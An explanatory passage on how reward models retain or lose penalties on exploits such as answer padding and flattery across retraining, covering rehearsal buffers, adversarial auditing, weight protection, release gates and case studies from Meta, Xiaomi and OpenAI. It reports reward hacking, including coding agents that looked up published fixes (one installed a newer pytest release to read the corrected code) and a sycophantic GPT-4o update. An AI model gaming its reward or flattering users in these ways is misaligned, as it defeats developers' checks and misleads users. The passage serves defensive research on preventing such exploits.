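Rehearsal can also preserve a learned reward predictor while the policy forgets. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studied agents that learned several tasks in sequence while still training on stored experience. On a task that the policy always forgot, the reward predictor finished three runs with 99% to 106% of its original ability to distinguish successful steps from unrewarded ones. Without stored experience, later training completely overwrote the agents' internal representations.

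Some developers of reward models use far more than 1% as a precaution. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a model that judges each step of a mathematical solution. Half of its training data were correct steps, and the other half were errors written by current and past versions of an adversary. They included the past errors to prevent forgetting but did not test the model without them. None of these studies measured the smallest share that preserves a penalty on an exploit, so the 1% figure from work on policies is a poor guide to how many padding pairs a reward model needs.

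### Keeping only the difficult examples

Selective buffers keep examples that the current model still gets wrong. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), a method from Beigi, Jin and colleagues, uses one. ARA leaves the reward model fixed and trains two other models. The Hacker is a policy that looks for exploits, and the Auditor is a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. When developers later train the real policy, they multiply each answer's reward score by that probability raised to the power of 2 or 3. In one test, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With a power of 2, an answer at 0.89 keeps 79% of its score and an answer at 0.21 keeps 4%.

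The buffer holds 1,000 of the Hacker's past answers. An answer enters only if a separate geometric measure suggests it is an exploit and the Auditor still misclassifies it as genuine. When the buffer is full, the method removes answers that the Auditor now identifies easily. The Auditor trains on a mixture of answers from the buffer and the current Hacker. The researchers describe this as a form of fictitious play that prevents forgetting.

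The eviction rule could let a patched exploit return, although this is an inference that the researchers don't report. Suppose the Auditor learns to recognise padding. The padded answers leave the buffer, and the Hacker stops padding because it no longer raises its reward. Neither the buffer nor the Hacker then supplies padded examples, and further training on flattery may overwrite what the Auditor learned. True fictitious play would avoid this because it keeps the opponent's full history.

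ARA has a partial safeguard, because the Hacker can rediscover padded answers if the Auditor starts missing them, and they then qualify for the buffer. But the researchers freeze the Auditor before training the real policy, so it would keep missing any exploit it stopped catching late in the contest. Keeping a few easy examples of every known exploit would help guard against this with little extra effort.

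The published ablation varies only the buffer's size. Reducing it from 1,000 answers to 250 raised the rate of flattery from 36.4% to 40.7% and the rate of cheating on coding tests from 18.4% to 25.0%. Doubling it to 2,000 changed little. A larger buffer helped up to a point, but perhaps by supplying more varied examples rather than by preserving old ones. No run removed the buffer or changed the eviction rule, and the researchers did not retest the final Auditor on exploits from early in the contest.

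*Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) uses a similar rule for preference data. It queues examples that the models fail on, returns to them later and drops each one once the models judge it correctly.

Developers can instead keep the easy examples and change how often they train on them. *Replay on Demand* (2026) increases the share of old data when the model's loss on that data rises above its original level. Applied to a reward model, this method would replay few padding examples while the padding penalty held and more when it weakened. The method can detect forgetting only on the stored examples, so it would miss a weakened padding penalty if none of those examples contained padding.

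Old data can also be selected for variety. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023), Peng, Song and colleagues grouped prompts by meaning and rehearsed the highest-scoring answers from each group. This protects a policy's skills across many subjects, but it would not preserve a patch, because that requires the bad answers as well as the good ones.

### Protecting the old weights

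If developers cannot keep old pairs, they can try to protect the weights that those pairs shaped. Elastic weight consolidation, which Liang and colleagues applied to GANs, first measures how much each weight matters to the old data. It then trains on the new data with an added penalty:

new loss + (λ / 2) × sum of F_i × (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is a weight's old value, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and F_i is the weight's importance, usually the average squared gradient of the old loss with respect to that weight. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the formula as approximate Bayesian updating, in which the old training provides the prior belief about the weights.

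In the earlier warm-start example, a patch had set the weights for length and disagreement to (−1, 0), and training on corrections moved them to (0.44, 1.08), so padding raised the reward again. If length is treated as four times as important as disagreement, the smallest weighted change that fits the new pairs gives about (−0.31, 2.08), which still penalizes padding. If the old pairs show that only length matters, the result is (−1, 3), which keeps the full penalty.

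The method stores no preference pairs but does not save space. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the old weights and their importances take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Developers also have to measure the importances before they discard the data.

A well-learned patch may get too little protection. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that the penalty had almost no effect when the researchers measured importance after training converged, because the gradients were then close to zero. Judging from the formula, the same could happen in a reward model. If a concise answer leads a padded one by 1 point, the squared gradient on a single length weight is 0.27², or 0.072. At a lead of 3 points it is 0.002, about 32 times smaller. One possible remedy is to measure importance earlier in training.

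Elastic weight consolidation has had mixed results in other kinds of model. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that it greatly reduces forgetting on altered images of digits but slightly slows learning of new tasks. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it reduced an agent's forgetting but did not eliminate it, and changing the settings made little difference. The researchers suggest that a stronger penalty also makes new tasks harder to learn. A reward model would face this conflict whenever a new patch had to change a weight that an old patch relied on.

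Other methods restrict the direction of training. *HPSv3++* (2026) updates a reward model for images with orthogonal gradient descent, which removes from each update the part along directions important to the old data. In the two-weight example, removing the length component from the direction (0.8, 0.6) leaves only the disagreement component, and training again reaches (−1, 3). The small add-on that Marta and colleagues trained doesn't change the old weights, but it can still outweigh an old penalty in the final score.

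### Copying the old reward model's scores

Distillation preserves a model's outputs instead of its weights. Developers keep a frozen copy of the old reward model and train the new one on

new loss + α × average of (new score − old score)²

The answers used in the second term determine what the new model retains. If developers use only the new pairs there, the old scores may contradict the new labels. In the two-weight example, the old model scores the better answer 0.8 points below the other, while the target from the new labels is a 1-point lead. Weighting both targets equally produces a lead of only 0.1, with weights of (−0.28, 0.54). The new model still penalizes padding, but mainly because it has learned less from the new pairs. If developers copy the old scores only on padded answers, the new model can meet both requirements with weights of (−1, 3).

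Distillation therefore needs padded answers, but not their original labels. A reward model cannot write answers, but developers could save the round 1 policy, have it write padded answers and score them with the old reward model. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a language model with 2 million parameters learned addition, reversing digits, sorting and modular addition in sequence. Adding examples that the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting. Nobody in these studies tried this method with an exploit.

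Copying the old reward model's scores preserves its mistakes as well as its penalties. If it scored padding −1 and flattery +0.8, copying its scores on flattering answers would work against the new patch against flattery. Developers can avoid this conflict by leaving out answers that the new patch covers, but that doesn't remove errors they haven't noticed.

The only direct test on reward models gave a discouraging result. Pathmanathan and Huang used a method related to distillation that keeps the reward model's internal representation of an answer close to the old one, and it raised accuracy by less than a point (the last row of their results). They tried only one version, on one dataset, and describe the question as open.

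### Taking the lowest score from several reward models

With their larger reward models, Wolf and colleagues came close to the results of accumulating data by combining saved models. When developers take the lowest score that any saved model gives, an exploit pays only if every one of them overvalues it. Consider the two models that the replace rule produced with a fresh start:

| Reward model | Padding | Flattery |
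|---|---|---|
| After the padding patch | −1 | +0.8 |
| After the flattery patch | +1 | −1 |
| Average score | 0 | −0.1 |
| Lowest score | −1 | −1 |

Taking the minimum restores both penalties in full, without any old pairs.

The scores must be on the same scale for this to work. If all of one model's scores were ten points higher than the others', it would almost never give the lowest score, so its penalties would rarely have any effect. Developers therefore need to adjust each model's scores against the same set of reference answers.

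Taking the minimum score also keeps every model's unjustified penalties. Suppose each model wrongly gives a low score to 5% of good answers, independently of the others. With ten models, about 40% of good answers (1 − 0.95^10) will get a low score from at least one model. The policy may then learn to write cautious answers that no model scores low.

Taking the lowest score doesn't correct errors that all the models share, because if all ten scores are inflated, the lowest is too. Reward models built on the same base or trained on overlapping data are likely to share many errors. Saved models therefore protect well against exploits that someone has already patched, but poorly against those that nobody has noticed.

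### Checks that retraining cannot change

Developers can enforce some penalties outside the reward model, using a program that stays the same from round to round. Such a program can count words, run tests or check a calculation. Juneja and colleagues used one to label their adversary's errors. It compares each altered step with a reference solution, checking for algebraic equivalence, matching numbers and units, and division by zero.

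Such a check still works after old preference data is discarded, but it covers only what a program can verify. A word limit would stop the longest answers, but a policy could pad every answer up to the limit, and some questions need longer answers. The check must also apply to the policy's own answers. Juneja and colleagues' program can test whether a theorem's conditions hold, but the reward model trained with its labels still accepted solutions that ignored those conditions. They suggest that the adversary rarely made this kind of error, so the reward model had few examples to learn from.

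In software engineering, a regression test checks that a new version has not broken something that used to work. Developers can test each new reward model on the fixed pairs for each old exploit and refuse to train a policy on any model that fails. Sangfor tested its guard model this way, allowing it to get at most five points worse on each earlier threat. Scoring a few thousand pairs takes far less computing than a round of training.

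The limit has to allow for chance. Suppose a sound reward model has a 96% chance of ranking each of 100 padding pairs correctly, independently of the others, and the gate blocks any model that scores 90% or less. The gate would wrongly block a sound model about 0.7% of the time. With 20 exploits and a separate test for each, it would do so about 13% of the time. If the true accuracy on one exploit had fallen to 85%, the gate would catch it about 94% of the time. Larger test sets reduce both kinds of error.

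Each exploit needs its own test result, because averages and general benchmarks can hide a loss. Adv-RM raised the score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, only from 83.29 to 83.99, even though it made the model much harder to attack. Pathmanathan and Huang tested reward models on answers altered with added verbosity, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. Their patched model resisted these changes better on average but did slightly worse with capitals, which a gate based on the average would have missed.

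Language models can easily produce such tests for new prompts, but developers must choose carefully which answer to alter. Pathmanathan and Huang altered the better answer in each pair and checked that it still won. A padding test should instead compare a concise answer with a padded copy of it and check that the concise one wins.

Developers can look for variants that the fixed pairs miss by repeating the attack that originally found the exploit, although this takes 192 processor-hours per reward model if it needs as much compute as Adv-RM. They should also keep some pairs out of routine use, because if they train several reward models and always choose the one with the best test results, those results will gradually become too optimistic.

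A release gate detects a lost penalty but does not restore it. Developers who kept the old training pairs can add them back and retrain. Those who kept only the test pairs would have to train on those, and would then need new pairs for the test.

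## When old preferences should be dropped, and what developers do

An archive of old preferences also contains mistakes, outdated judgements and text that developers may have to erase. These are good reasons to stop using some old pairs unchanged in training, but most are reasons to correct the pairs or give them less weight rather than delete them.

| Reason | Best response | Effect on an old patch |
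|---|---|---|
| Annotators made consistent errors or followed an older guideline | Relabel, or delete if that costs too much | None, if the patch's own labels are still right |
| People's preferences have changed | Relabel or delete the pairs on that subject | None, if the patch concerns another subject |
| The current policy no longer writes such answers | Down-weight | Shrinks because the patch worked |
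| The reward model cannot fit old and new pairs together | Down-weight, or use a larger model | Newer pairs may outweigh it |
| Training takes too long | Sample fewer old pairs | Shrinks, unless developers reserve places for it |
| The law requires erasure | Delete | Disappears, unless developers write replacement pairs |

### Deleting and relabelling

Consistent labelling errors are a strong reason to remove data. Suppose an early guideline asked for thorough answers, and annotators preferred the padded answer in 200 pairs. A later patch adds 50 pairs in which the padded answer loses. A reward model with a single weight for length, trained on all 250 pairs, would have a weight of ln(200/50), or +1.39, so it would still reward padding. Deleting the 200 pairs lets the patch work. Relabelling them under the new guideline is better, because many of them would then also show the padded answer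 losing.

Scattered disagreement between annotators is a much weaker reason to drop preference data. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CharacterFlywheel* while developing the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging. The team trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one annotator's label chosen at random. On test pairs with unanimous labels, the first model's accuracy was 70.86% and the second's was 70.96%, compared with 66.84% before training. Dropping the contested pairs brought no benefit, perhaps because it also left less data. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement.

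When preferences change, labels that were right when they were collected now train the model toward the wrong behavior. *COPR* gives the example of a social media chatbot that has to keep up with current opinion without forgetting historical facts. Accumulating data adapts slowly to such a change, while the replace rule adapts immediately. If annotators preferred a formal tone for nine rounds and then switched to a casual one, the accumulated old labels would outnumber the new ones nine to one in round 10, and the two would not be equal in number until round 18.

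This is probably the best argument for the replace rule, but it applies only to the pairs about tone. A change in preferred tone is no reason to discard pairs in which a padded answer lost. To remove only the tone pairs, developers need to record when and why they collected each pair, and which guideline the annotators followed.

Privacy law can force developers to delete old preference data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in some circumstances have a company erase their personal data, which may include conversations that annotators compared. A patch does not depend on any particular person's conversation, so developers can replace a deleted pair by writing a new prompt and producing a concise and a padded answer to it. A warm-started reward model still carries the influence of deleted pairs in its weights. If developers have to remove that influence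 too, they need a fresh start, and the penalty on padding then depends entirely on the replacement pairs. Nie and colleagues reduce the privacy problem by filtering out identifying details before annotators see the conversations.

### Weighting data towards the current policy

Old pairs can also be correct but irrelevant to what the policy writes now. This matters most when the reward model lacks the capacity to fit all the pairs. Suppose an early policy wrote answers that were too short, so 100 old pairs favour the longer answer. The current policy writes answers that are too long, so 100 new pairs favour the shorter one. If the reward model has a single weight for length, fitting it to all 200 pairs makes that weight zero, and the policy gets no guidance on length. If each old pair counts as a tenth of a pair, the weight becomes ln(10/100), or −2.3, and the policy learns to shorten its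 answers. A more flexible reward model could fit both sets without this adjustment.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this argument into a method. They assume that the reward model generally cannot match human preferences exactly, so it should be most accurate on the answers that the current policy writes. Their method keeps the original labels and multiplies the loss on each pair by

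w = [π_now(better) × π_now(worse)] / [π_old(better) × π_old(worse)]

where π_now and π_old are the probabilities that the current policy and the policy that wrote the pair give to each answer. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

The formula also gives less weight to pairs that contain old exploits. Suppose a patch has made a padded answer 100 times less likely and the concise answer in the same pair twice as likely. The pair's weight is then 0.02, so 50 such pairs count as much as one pair at full weight. If the longer answer was preferred in 20 other pairs that keep their full weight, the reward model's weight on length rises from −0.92 to +3.0, and padding raises the reward again. The patch loses its influence because it made padded answers rare, much as it does under the replace rule. Ackermann and colleagues do not discuss patched exploits, so this is an inference from their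 formula.

In practice they greatly weakened the correction, because importance weights can vary too widely for stable training. In their language-model experiments they raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 0.02 into 0.996. Even a pair that had become e^200 times less likely would keep 82% of its weight, so an old patch would lose little of its influence.

Their results therefore provide little evidence about strong down-weighting. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained in the ordinary way beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, as judged by the gold reward. The full method raised this to 73.6% without new labels, but it also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate run with one random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.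 About two thirds of the gain in that run came from the changed penalty. Larger exponents, up to 0.03, brought no further improvement.

Down-weighting is still safer than deletion because it is reversible. If the policy starts padding its answers again, padded answers become more likely, so the old pairs regain their weight at the next retraining.

The weights also change when the policy restarts, because they should reflect the policy that is about to train against the reward model. If that is the original policy, which wrote the pairs in round 1, then w is 1 for those pairs and they keep their full weight. Developers who calculated the weights from last round's policy would discount behaviour that the restarted policy is likely to produce. To calculate the weights, developers need to know which policy wrote each answer, which Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation.

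Developers can protect a patch by exempting it from the weighting. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for a robot that folds clothes. Each training iteration reduces the sampling share of every old set of the robot's own attempts by 2%, which halves it about every 34 iterations. Human demonstrations and corrections keep fixed shares. Applied to preference data, such a rule would gradually reduce the share of ordinary pairs while keeping each patch's share fixed.

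Developers can also adapt the reward model instead of reweighting its data. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model trained on older preferences adapts to the newest policy's answers throughout reinforcement learning. The policy improved faster on the true reward, but this does not show whether the reward model still penalized answers the policy had stopped writing.

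### Early practice

One of the first systems to learn from human comparisons discarded old labels on purpose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between short video clips. They collected about 5,500 labels per game but trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000, so that new labels would have enough weight as the agent's behaviour changed. At the end of training, the newest 500 labels made up 17% of the labels in use, compared with 9% if none had been discarded. By then the system had dropped 2,500 labels, including all 500 comparisons of the untrained agent's play.

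Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start, and the results were poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. This is good evidence that a reward model needs new labels, but it does not show that the old ones were harmful, because they did not compare the buffer with keeping every label. Sampling new labels more often would have given the new labels the same emphasis without discarding the old ones. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label in their Atari experiments a year later.

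At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh feedback, as they describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *COPR* describes their approach as retraining that needs all the historical data, and Wolf and colleagues report that the policy restarted each time from the same fine-tuned model. If both are right, Anthropic was already combining accumulated data with policy restarts, the two choices that later did best in Wolf and colleagues' comparisons.

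At one stage of developing Llama 2 in 2023, Meta trained the policy only on samples from the previous round, and the new version was worse at writing rhymes. Those samples were answers for the policy to learn from rather than preference data for a reward model, so the case provides no evidence about whether a reward model would forget a penalty.

### Recent practice

Accumulating is now the textbook method, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds it into its procedure for RLHF in repeated rounds.

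Nie and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from a commercial product. They started their reward models from Llama 3.1 and trained each one on all the preference data available at the time. The table gives the accuracy of four successive reward models on the main set of chat comparisons, split by the batch that the test pairs came from:

| Training data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
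|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy on the September batch held steady as newer data arrived. Nie and colleagues credit this to changing their annotation guidelines as little as possible, so old and new labels rarely conflicted. Stable guidelines therefore remove one of the main reasons for discarding old data.

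The reward models did much worse on batches they had not yet trained on, scoring 55% to 62%, where guessing would score 50%. Each batch evidently contained much that the earlier ones did not. A reward model trained only on the December batch might do just as badly on September's, but Nie and colleagues did not train one.

They also patched particular faults. The reward model favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi, so the team collected extra preference pairs and added new examples for the policy. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, so the team changed the guidelines and the data mixture, and emojis became less frequent over the next three versions. Neither correction shows that the old data were necessary, since no version left them out.

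Filtering new pairs gives some protection that does not depend on old data. Nie and colleagues screen pairs for differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model does not learn to judge by such surface features. In the padding and flattery example, this would remove many of the pairs in which a long correction beats short flattery, along with the pressure they create to reward length. But it could also remove pairs in which a concise answer beats a padded one, which are evidence against rewarding padding.

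For the policy, Meta prefers recent data. For every version, it rebuilds one of its main training sets from the latest conversations. In a test with users, using prompts from the latest model's conversations increased engagement among active users by 10.6% compared with using prompts from earlier models' conversations. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), about an agent that operates computers, describes a similar approach. Before each training run, the agent's developers chose new reinforcement learning tasks and produced new demonstrations for tasks the previous model had failed.

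Replacing a policy's prompts and demonstrations does not remove a penalty from the reward model. A developer that "refreshes its data" could therefore be making a harmless update or losing a patch, depending on which data it replaces.

### Repairing the environment instead of the reward model

Some patches do not rely on preference data. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the technology company Xiaomi trained coding agents to fix bugs in real software projects, rewarding them for passing tests. Some agents looked up the published fix instead of working it out. One agent, assigned a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release to read the corrected code.

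Xiaomi's developers responded by deleting later changes from each project's history, erasing leftover files that could reveal the solution and restricting network access. A separate "hack agent" then tried the known exploits and searched for new ones. The developers blocked the exploits it found and reran it until it found no working exploit in any of the environments.

Retraining a reward model cannot undo this kind of patch, because an agent that cannot access the published fix cannot copy it, however high copying would score. But developers have to repeat the clean-up for every new environment, and it only works when the exploit depends on something they can remove. It cannot prevent padding, which requires only words.

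A second defence does rely on a learned grader. During training, this grader inspected groups of attempts at the same task and set the reward to zero for any attempt it confirmed had used a leaked answer. Suppose that four of 16 attempts pass honestly, two pass by copying and the rest fail. Without the correction, all six passing attempts score 1 against a group average of 0.375. Each has an advantage of 0.625, so training reinforces copying as strongly as honest work. With the correction, the average falls to 0.25, giving honest attempts an advantage of 0.75 and copied ones an advantage of −0.25. If Xiaomi retrained the grader without examples of copying, it could stop detecting copying, as any reward model might.

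The developers also turned past cases of cheating into training examples in which the model recognises the faulty reasoning and returns to the task. This is close to rehearsal for the policy. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run, although that figure excludes any cheating the checks missed.

### The GPT-4o flattery incident

An old penalty can also stop working when developers add a new reward alongside it. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together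 weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A simple formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − λ) × primary score + λ × user-rating score

where λ is the share given to user ratings. If flattery scores −1 on the primary signal and +2 on user ratings, its total is 3λ − 1. At λ = 0.2 flattery loses 0.4 points, and at λ = 0.4 it gains 0.2. The primary reward model has not changed, but once λ passes one third, flattery pays.

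In this example the developers have not lost any data, and the primary reward model still penalises flattery. Adding old preference pairs to its training set would help little, whereas reducing λ would solve the problem immediately. The most similar data rule is accumulating, where a patch stays in the training set but newer pairs can outweigh it.

The two causes also need different tests. If developers score their fixed pairs with the primary reward model alone, that model will pass, and they may conclude that the policy has merely retained an old behavior. They need to score the pairs with the total reward, because that is what the policy learns from.

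The incident is only a possible example of this process. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says other changes, involving memory and fresher data, may also have contributed. It has not published an experiment that separates their effects. Its usual offline tests and a trial with users gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it is adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Meta was more cautious with ratings of this kind. Nie and colleagues found them noisy and ended up using predicted thumbs-up ratings only to help select training examples for the policy.

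OpenAI's account does not give the weight of each reward, the amount of data behind it or the company's rule for keeping old preferences, so outsiders cannot tell whether the primary reward model had also lost part of its penalty on flattery. Meta discloses more, but its accuracy figures cover whole batches of preferences, so the loss of a single patch might not show up in them. Xiaomi's figure for confirmed cheating does not separate new exploits from old ones that have returned.
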